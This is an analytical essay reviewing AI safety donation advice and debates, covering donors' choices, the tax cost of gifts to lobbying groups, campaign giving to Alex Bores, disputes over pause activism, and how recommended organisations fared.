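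The list is less useful to people who don't know Mowshowitz, for two reasons. He leaves out groups he thinks are poor choices, but also those he doesn't know, those he lacks the confidence to list and those that asked not to appear, so readers can't tell why a group is missing. Several of his highest ratings also rest on private information. He says he has confirmed some big wins by the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance, but can't give details. Readers have to take this local knowledge on trust. For people who have none of their own and little time, he suggests comparing notes with someone they trust or giving to an organisation that regrants the money. He is confident in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and much less so in the LTFF, which he worries may favour insiders.

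### Richard Ngo's bets on his own taste

*My 2025 donations (so far)* describes how Richard Ngo took this approach with about $460,000, of which $100,000 was Manifund's money. He had cashed out some of his OpenAI shares for the first time, and his personal giving was more than ten times that of any earlier year.

| Recipient | Amount | How Ngo saw it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | $100,000 | Partly his own taste, partly a gift for the community |
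| Sahil, for work on "live theory" at groundless.ai | $100,000 | A bet on his research taste |
| Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons | $100,000 (Manifund) | For the community; would now give perhaps $50,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems research group | $50,000 | A bet on his research taste |
| Janus, who experiments with AI models' identities | $50,000 | A bet on his research taste |
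| *Inference Magazine*, for a public debate in London | About $25,000 | For the community; wouldn't fund it now |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, for agent foundations conferences | $20,000 | Partly his own taste, partly a gift for the community |
| *Palladium*, a magazine about governance and politics | $15,000 | Something that "someone should fund" |

Ngo began by giving "on behalf of the AI safety community" and ended by giving to whatever excited him personally. He holds a tiny share of the community's money, so copying what everyone else would fund adds little. Other donors can't supply the unusual opinions he has spent years developing. When a commenter asked what had changed his mind about public outreach, Ngo answered that he used to attribute other people's great successes to luck and now thinks skill explains much more of them, so he would rather find a few exceptional thinkers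 than recruit many people and hope some succeed.

He classifies about $200,000 of the $460,000 as following the new rule. In one case his giving attracted other money instead of displacing it, since SFF matched his Lightcone gift, though he didn't know beforehand that it would. But the post includes no test of whether his taste is good. He picked people he has productive conversations with, which is limited evidence about the quality of their research. He says he is unsure whether Sahil's plans will achieve their vision. His latest idea is to spend most of his next donation budget on research assistants for himself, which might be an excellent use of the money, but no outside grantmaker would check it.

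### The tax price of lobbying

Lobbying groups and campaigns fit the case for small donors well because the law restricts large funders, but US donors can't deduct gifts to them. For someone with a 35% tax rate, a $10,000 gift to a 501(c)(3) costs $6,500 after tax, the same as a $6,500 gift to a 501(c)(4). The 501(c)(4) gift therefore has to do about 1.54 times as much good per dollar (10,000 ÷ 6,500) to break even. At a 22% rate the figure is 1.28. For the many Americans who take the standard deduction instead of itemising, it was exactly 1 in 2025. Since 2026 a new law has let them deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charities, or $2,000 for couples filing jointly, so only their gifts beyond that limit cost the same either way.

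The same law lowers the hurdle for some rich donors. People who itemise can no longer deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give to charity. An AI company engineer with an income of $3 million who gives away $15,000 therefore gets no federal tax benefit, so both kinds of gift cost the same. Giving shares instead of cash also changes the calculation, because of capital gains tax.

In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025), an October EA Forum thread, one reader asked whether lobbying groups were really 50% more effective. Eevee replied that this wasn't quite the claim, explaining that big foundations can easily fill a 501(c)(3)'s funding gap but face restrictions on giving to a 501(c)(4), so an individual's money is more useful there, other things being equal. The restrictions aren't absolute, since Americans for Responsible Innovation had received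 large Open Philanthropy grants for both its 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) work, according to the same thread.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety records, recommended two lobbying groups in that thread, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project. He added that some gifts to politicians and political action committees (PACs), which raise money for elections, "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s". If he is right, a donor with a 35% tax rate would do more good with such a gift than with a deductible one, unless the best 501(c)(3) does more than 3.25 times as much good per dollar as the best 501(c)(4). But he published no reasoning for the 5x estimate and offered details only to permanent US residents considering gifts of at least $20,000.

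### Moving money from research to advocacy

In April 2026, a post on the EA Forum urged donors to stop funding AI safety research and fund lobbying instead, arguing that companies can ignore safety research unless a law makes them use it. The post cited grants of tens of millions of dollars to research and training groups, including nearly $40 million to MATS, which trains new researchers, and $36.6 million to Redwood Research. The Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million.

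The contrast is real but exaggerated. The $100 million seems to be all federal lobbying spending by 11 big technology companies, which lobby about many things besides AI. OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the safety group. The author also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A commenter named five more, each over $1 million, and the author conceded that searching the database for the word "policy" hadn't been a robust method.

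Dickens agreed with the general idea but thought the post was wrong to divide groups by tax status. MIRI, Palisade and the PauseAI groups are 501(c)(3)s or their equivalents, do advocacy, and were mostly short of money too. If large funders dislike advocacy about extinction, he argued, groups that do it will struggle whatever their tax status. The author replied that foundations can at least legally support a 501(c)(3), so the funding gap should be widest for lobbying groups. Dickens accepted the logic but said the difference wasn't obvious in practice. He also noted that donors find it hard to tell which lobbyists are good, because most of their work is hidden. His favourite, ControlAI, accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more.

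The gap soon narrowed for at least one group. The April post had recommended Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that Anthropic had given an initial $20 million. By the end of June the group had raised $80 million, with none of the increase coming from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A small donation to the group now matters less, but smaller lobbying groups may be as short of money as before.

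### Alex Bores

Campaign gifts are the best answer to the worry about funging, because the law caps what each person can give and no foundation can make up the rest. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (October 2025), Eric Neyman asked readers to give up to the $7,000 limit to Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

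Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. He estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, and a cost of $300 per additional vote. Spending $300,000 would therefore raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at about $188,000 per point. Neyman reduced the estimated benefit by 10% because a well-funded Bores might provoke his opponents to spend more, which raised the cost to about $208,000 per point. He then counted launch-day donations as 2.5 times as valuable, since early donations attract endorsements, and arrived at roughly $85,000 per point.

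The value of winning is much harder to estimate. Neyman supposed that wise rather than unwise US government decisions would change x-risk by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of this, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better. He doubled the result to account for jobs Bores might hold later, and got a reduction in x-risk of 1 in 5,000. Taken together, his estimates imply that $1 million given on launch day would cut x-risk by about 1 in 42,500. In the simplified version of Dickens's model, $1 million of alignment research would raise the chance of solving alignment by 1 in 16,000. The two figures measure different things and both rest on guesses, but they don't clearly show that the campaign was a better use of money. Neyman preferred it because he thought billionaires already funded the best technical work, and because Bores might steer government money to safety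 research.

Dickens rebuilt the first half of the model and found it reasonable but much less certain. His middle range for the cost of a percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000, mainly because nobody knows what a vote costs. He also thought a 10% allowance for provoking opponents was too small. An industry observer quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly doubted that the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future would exist if Anthropic hadn't pushed for AI laws. The group launched with more than $100 million and made Bores its top target.

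In a later post, Neyman rated December gifts to Bores about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities such as the LTFF, which is enough to outweigh any tax disadvantage. But campaign gifts are public, and Neyman believed the Trump administration was probably holding donations to Democrats against some job applicants. He advised AI safety researchers without a recent record of such gifts to give a lot or nothing, because a $250 gift wasn't worth the damage to their careers.

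Transformer reported in *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* that employees of AI companies, particularly Anthropic, went on to give directly to midterm campaigns at an unusual rate. Even Abramovitch commented that he agreed with basically all of Neyman's reasons. Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher. Neyman had thought a loss more likely than a win, so the result is little evidence of whether the bet was a good one.

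## Where the writers disagree, and how their choices have fared

Dickens and Todd published their views on many of the same organisations about a month apart in late 2024, and they often disagreed. The table covers seven of the groups mentioned most often. It also includes comments by Scott Alexander and Mikhail Samin on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. Samin runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, Dickens's first choice that year.

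| Organisation | Dickens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | Would fund it if he had more money | Mowshowitz: "clear number one". Ngo: gave $100,000. Todd: faces a large shortfall |
| MIRI | Fifth choice in 2024, rated higher in 2025 | Samin: the best default choice; has given over $60,000 since 2021 |
| PauseAI US | Second choice in 2024, first in 2025 | Samin: probably does net harm |
| Palisade | Fourth choice in 2024, still a favourite in 2025 | Alexander: could make good use of more money |
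| Center for AI Safety | Good, but already well funded | Todd: could use more. Samin: very competent; gave $1,000 |
| METR | Might fund it if he had a lot more money | Todd: computing costs are growing fast. Alexander: could make good use of more money |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Would not fund it | Todd: suggested it |

Some of these conflicts are about facts. Dickens saw that the Center for AI Safety had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy and just under $1 million from SFF, and decided it didn't need his donation. Todd, who had just helped allocate SFF's latest grants, thought it could use more money. Todd is the better guide to the group's funding needs because he had assessed SFF's applicants, while Dickens relied on public documents. But Dickens had another reason not to donate, which applied even if the group needed money. He loved its one-sentence statement on extinction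 risk and its work on SB 1047, but expected a new donation to be spread over many things he liked less.

The writers disagree about the quality of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's work. Dickens's favourite among its reports proposed that AI companies appoint risk advisers to challenge their decisions, but he thought the advisers should be able to veto those decisions. Founders Pledge recommended the think tank too.

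The disagreement over METR is about strategy. Governments could use METR's tests to decide when to halt AI development, but Dickens wants to halt it now, so he sees little value in them. A donor who expects governments to act only after a frightening test result should rate METR much higher.

Dickens explained his view of Lightcone with made-up numbers. Suppose AI safety has ten kinds of work, each worth 1 point on average, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better. Lightcone is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, which is more than the average group but less than well-chosen policy work, which is worth 5. Lightcone would have to improve everything by 50% to match the policy work. Mowshowitz could accept the arithmetic but think that Lightcone helps more, or that policy groups achieve less, than Dickens assumed.

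Ngo and Dickens moved in opposite directions in 2025, when Ngo gave up on public outreach and Dickens became more confident that protests work.

### Pause activism and the goodwill of AI companies

Dickens argued for working against AI companies partly by citing insiders who had failed. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research, and a year later the heads of its alignment team complained that they had never received it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million to get a board seat. The board later fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned and the safety-minded members lost their seats.

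Alexander replied that Dickens had counted only the failures. He cited Abraham Lincoln, who helped end slavery by winning power in a government that enforced it, and Jimmy Carter, who by Alexander's account became governor of Georgia by pretending to be a racist, then ended segregation there. Alexander also imagined that no one who worried about alignment had founded an AI company. He guessed that the leaders would be Google, Meta and Baidu, one to five years further behind and with little interest in safety. He wasn't sure this would be better, because he doubted anyone would have used the extra years well.

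He was undecided about activism overall, and listed six questions that would settle it for him:

1. How likely is pause activism to work?
2. If it works, does anyone have a plan for using the pause?
3. Does campaigning now help a later campaign, when the danger may be more obvious, or take its place?
4. How much goodwill at AI companies does activism cost for each percentage point it adds to the chance of a useful pause, and would other tactics or laws cost less?
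5. If it does cost goodwill, can activists and moderates play bad cop and good cop, or will the activists poison relations for everyone?
6. How much does the risk of doom depend on whether AI companies are friendly or hostile towards alignment researchers?

Alexander thought most about the last question. He imagined Altman and his executives deciding whether 10% or 20% of their copies of a future model, GPT-6, should work on alignment while AI was improving at its fastest. If they associated alignment with people they hated, they might choose the lower number. He wasn't sure that even five more bills like SB 1047 would make up for that. He favoured activism that achieves a lot for the goodwill it uses up, and preparing a pause campaign to launch once AI was visibly transforming the world.

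Dickens accepted the point about one-sided examples and became less certain. But he thought Alexander's picture depended on three assumptions: alignment is fairly easy, AI improves gradually, and company leaders can be persuaded, mainly by making safety seem cool. He didn't expect protests to work either and was only choosing the least bad plan. Alexander agreed that he was assuming gradual progress, but thought persuasion was the easy part, since the companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings about their budgets.

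OpenAI's broken promise is a problem for Alexander's argument because it concerned almost exactly the decision he cares about. OpenAI made the promise when it had a prominent alignment team and many friends in the field. Goodwill may be necessary for getting computing power, but it clearly wasn't enough. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, asked why so many safety-minded employees had left OpenAI if staying was so valuable.

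In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Executives were evidently still willing to discuss slowing down after nearly two more years of protests, which is slight evidence against Alexander's fear. This doesn't show that the protests helped, because AI had also become far more capable, and in July more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. The executives also didn't adopt the protesters' goal. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

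Dickens supports some kinds of protest, but he declined to fund Stop AI because its tactics might turn the public against the cause. Its members have blocked traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. By 2025 he had read more of the research on disruptive protests and found it mixed. He considered the office blockades morally justified but not very effective.

All this matters only if a pause is worth having, which Matthew Barnett questioned in the same thread. He argued that a utilitarian who doesn't mind whether people or machines inhabit the future should see the long-term outcome as about equally good either way, if misaligned AIs would be conscious and build a flourishing civilisation of their own. That utilitarian then has to weigh the risk that AI kills billions of people soon against the certainty that billions will die of old age during a pause. Dickens said this argument was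 better than any of the arguments for speed he had considered. He answered that animals evolved to feel happiness because it was useful, so AIs probably wouldn't feel it by default, but he admitted he hadn't examined this belief much. Barnett pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains AIs through rewards, resembles the way animals learn.

### Samin's charge against PauseAI US

Samin's main complaint was about a protest in February 2024 against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to Samin, OpenAI was only helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with open-source cybersecurity tools, and discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans. Most of the protesters had come because of extinction risk, and those he talked to felt the message was deceptive once they learned the details. He also said that PauseAI's website had once claimed that bad actors would more likely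 than not use AI to shut down the internet and make society collapse, and that anyone who knew about cybersecurity would have stopped listening there. PauseAI Global edited the claim after he raised it. He concluded that donations to PauseAI US do net harm and urged Dickens to give to PauseAI Global instead, if he had to fund either.

Dickens had already read an argument about the protest between Samin and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. He agreed that the message was misleading but didn't find it egregious. Intentional deception would have been close to a dealbreaker for him, but he saw no sign of it from Elmore. She seemed to have misunderstood Samin's objection, which Dickens had to read twice. He thought both could have handled the dispute better, and he left his ranking unchanged.

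Neither Samin nor Dickens was neutral. Samin invited potential funders to contact him in the same comment, and Dickens planned to fund Samin's group. But Samin also recommended MIRI as the default choice and praised several other groups, so he wasn't just seeking money for himself. Dickens knew some people at PauseAI and had already given to PauseAI Global.

Samin didn't show that PauseAI US does more harm than good, because he didn't estimate what the protests achieve or how much harm a misleading slogan does. Still, the incident should probably have bothered Dickens more than it did. He likes PauseAI for saying what it means, and he distrusts groups that talk about ordinary AI risks instead of extinction because extinction sounds weird. Protesters who worried about extinction but marched under a slogan about the Pentagon were doing what he dislikes in those groups.

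Greg Colbourn, who had recently given to both PauseAI groups, argued that people can't insist on perfection when time is short and hardly anyone is campaigning. Samin answered that manipulation tends to backfire, which matters most when time is short. A month after making his charge, Samin reported that an SFF reviewer had a similar worry about his own project, fearing it might swamp effective altruism with newcomers who didn't share the movement's background assumptions. Donors who refuse to fund any campaign that might backfire will have trouble funding campaigns at all.

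### Reading Open Philanthropy's choices

In 2024 Dickens was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy. He believed it preferred respectable groups that play down extinction risk, and that it didn't want to fund anyone working against AI companies. He also noted that some of its employees would make money if those companies did well. He therefore adopted a rule of thumb against funding anything Open Philanthropy had funded.

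Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, called this position bizarre. He quoted a LessWrong saying, "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that even if Open Philanthropy often chooses badly, its support for a group doesn't make the group bad. He had more sympathy for the argument that a group with a big funder is less neglected.

Dickens then weakened his claim, saying he took a grant from Open Philanthropy as "weak to moderate evidence" that a policy group was following a strategy he didn't believe in. Once he had looked at what the group did, the grant gave him no further evidence. Nanda still disagreed with the premises but found the conclusion reasonable given them. The weaker claim is sensible, but it leaves the rule with little effect. Dickens had looked at all 28 groups, and he said the rule hadn't really affected his decision.

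Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy supplied a counterexample two days after Nanda's first comment. Lawsen had investigated a grant to Palisade that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended, and he was pleased to see the group in Dickens's top five. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy would sometimes fund a group Dickens admired for its focus on extinction. It doesn't show that anyone was following his advice, because the recommendation may have come before he published his list. One grant should lower confidence in a claim about a general tendency, but it can't refute the claim.

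The funder's refusals are even harder to interpret, because two organisations were involved. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures decided whether to fund them. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy employee lukeprog said that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He rejected the claim that it avoided anything "even slightly right of center", and said the limits were fuzzy and might change. Good Ventures later became open to more such grants, case by case. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily tell whether a conservative think tank without a grant was weak, or good but outside those limits.

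Groups can also lack funding because funders haven't got round to them. Alexander, who has sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, later named five organisations, including Palisade, METR and Apollo, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well, even by Coefficient Giving's own standards. He couldn't understand why Coefficient Giving said it needed more grantmakers to spend its money while groups like these still had funding gaps. This supports Todd's view that the lack of a grant is often weak evidence about a group's quality.

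### What happened to the organisations

In 2024 Dickens was nearly indifferent between the Center for AI Policy, his third choice, and Palisade, his fourth. The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Palisade received support from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and in late 2025 SFF was offering to match up to $900,000 of donations to it.

A former employee of the Center wrote a post-mortem that blamed both the organisation and its funders. The Center had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Funders demanded more of advocacy groups than of researchers, because bad advocacy can backfire or use up politicians' attention. The author estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. While writing the post-mortem, the author talked to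 people who knew the funders and came to put more of the blame on the Center's own mistakes.

The Center's staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three congressional offices had accepted their edits to draft bills. The author didn't claim to know how much difference this work had made.

Dickens had foreseen the Center's trouble with institutional funders, but small donors couldn't replace them. His entire $40,000 would have covered 2.5% of the $1.6 million the Center wanted for 2025. He gave it nothing, citing his limited budget, and encouraged foundations to support it instead. A donation to a neglected group can do a lot of good for its size, but if the group needs a large budget, a small donor is also relying on larger donors to fund the rest.

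PauseAI US needs far less money and has survived without grantmakers' support. Its supporters wrote letters against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025. The letters may have helped, but many state officials and other groups also opposed the moratorium, and such a lopsided vote probably didn't depend on any one campaign. By November 2025 the group was running a letter-writing campaign for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress. PauseAI Global wasn't among the leading candidates Dickens discussed in 2025.

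In 2024 he doubted that MIRI's planned book was a good idea. The book came out in 2025 with endorsements from prominent people he hadn't expected to support it, and he judged the launch to be around the 75th percentile of what he would have predicted a year earlier. SFF offered to match donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million. MIRI planned to hire more communications staff, keep promoting the book and work out how a global ban on superintelligence could operate. Neither the endorsements nor the matching offer shows that the book has changed policy.

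Samin's fund spent its money on the message testing it had promised, and later built a chatbot that discusses AI risk with the public and supplies data for the tests. Dickens liked the initial testing but was less sure that expanding it would be useful, so he gave the fund nothing more in 2025.

Ngo remained excited about his gift to Lightcone, which he described as a grant to its conference venue, Lighthaven. But he had grown a bit more sceptical of conferences in general, and wondered whether people go to them mainly to feel high-status.

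### Did the posts move money?

Ngo decided to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares after reading Todd, the largest sum anyone has publicly linked to one of these posts. The best evidence of Dickens's influence comes from Jens Aslaug, the reader who said Dickens's posts had inspired much of his giving. Aslaug gave about $21,000 to AI policy groups, more than half of what Dickens gives in a year. But Aslaug didn't know where the money would have gone without the posts, so some of it might have reached the same groups anyway.

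Other readers reported a weaker effect. Sarah Cheng returned to Dickens's 2024 post several times while planning her own year-end gifts, but didn't say what she chose. Stein-Perlman noticed that Dickens's ranking was negatively correlated with his own beliefs, which came largely from people he trusted. He didn't adopt the ranking, but said the post would make him think more for himself, or at least raise some of its points with those people. Colbourn's gifts to the two PauseAI groups aren't good evidence that the post influenced him, since he had reached much the same conclusions on his own.

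The comments had less effect on Dickens. They made him less sure about fighting AI companies and more impressed by MIRI, but didn't persuade him to drop PauseAI US.
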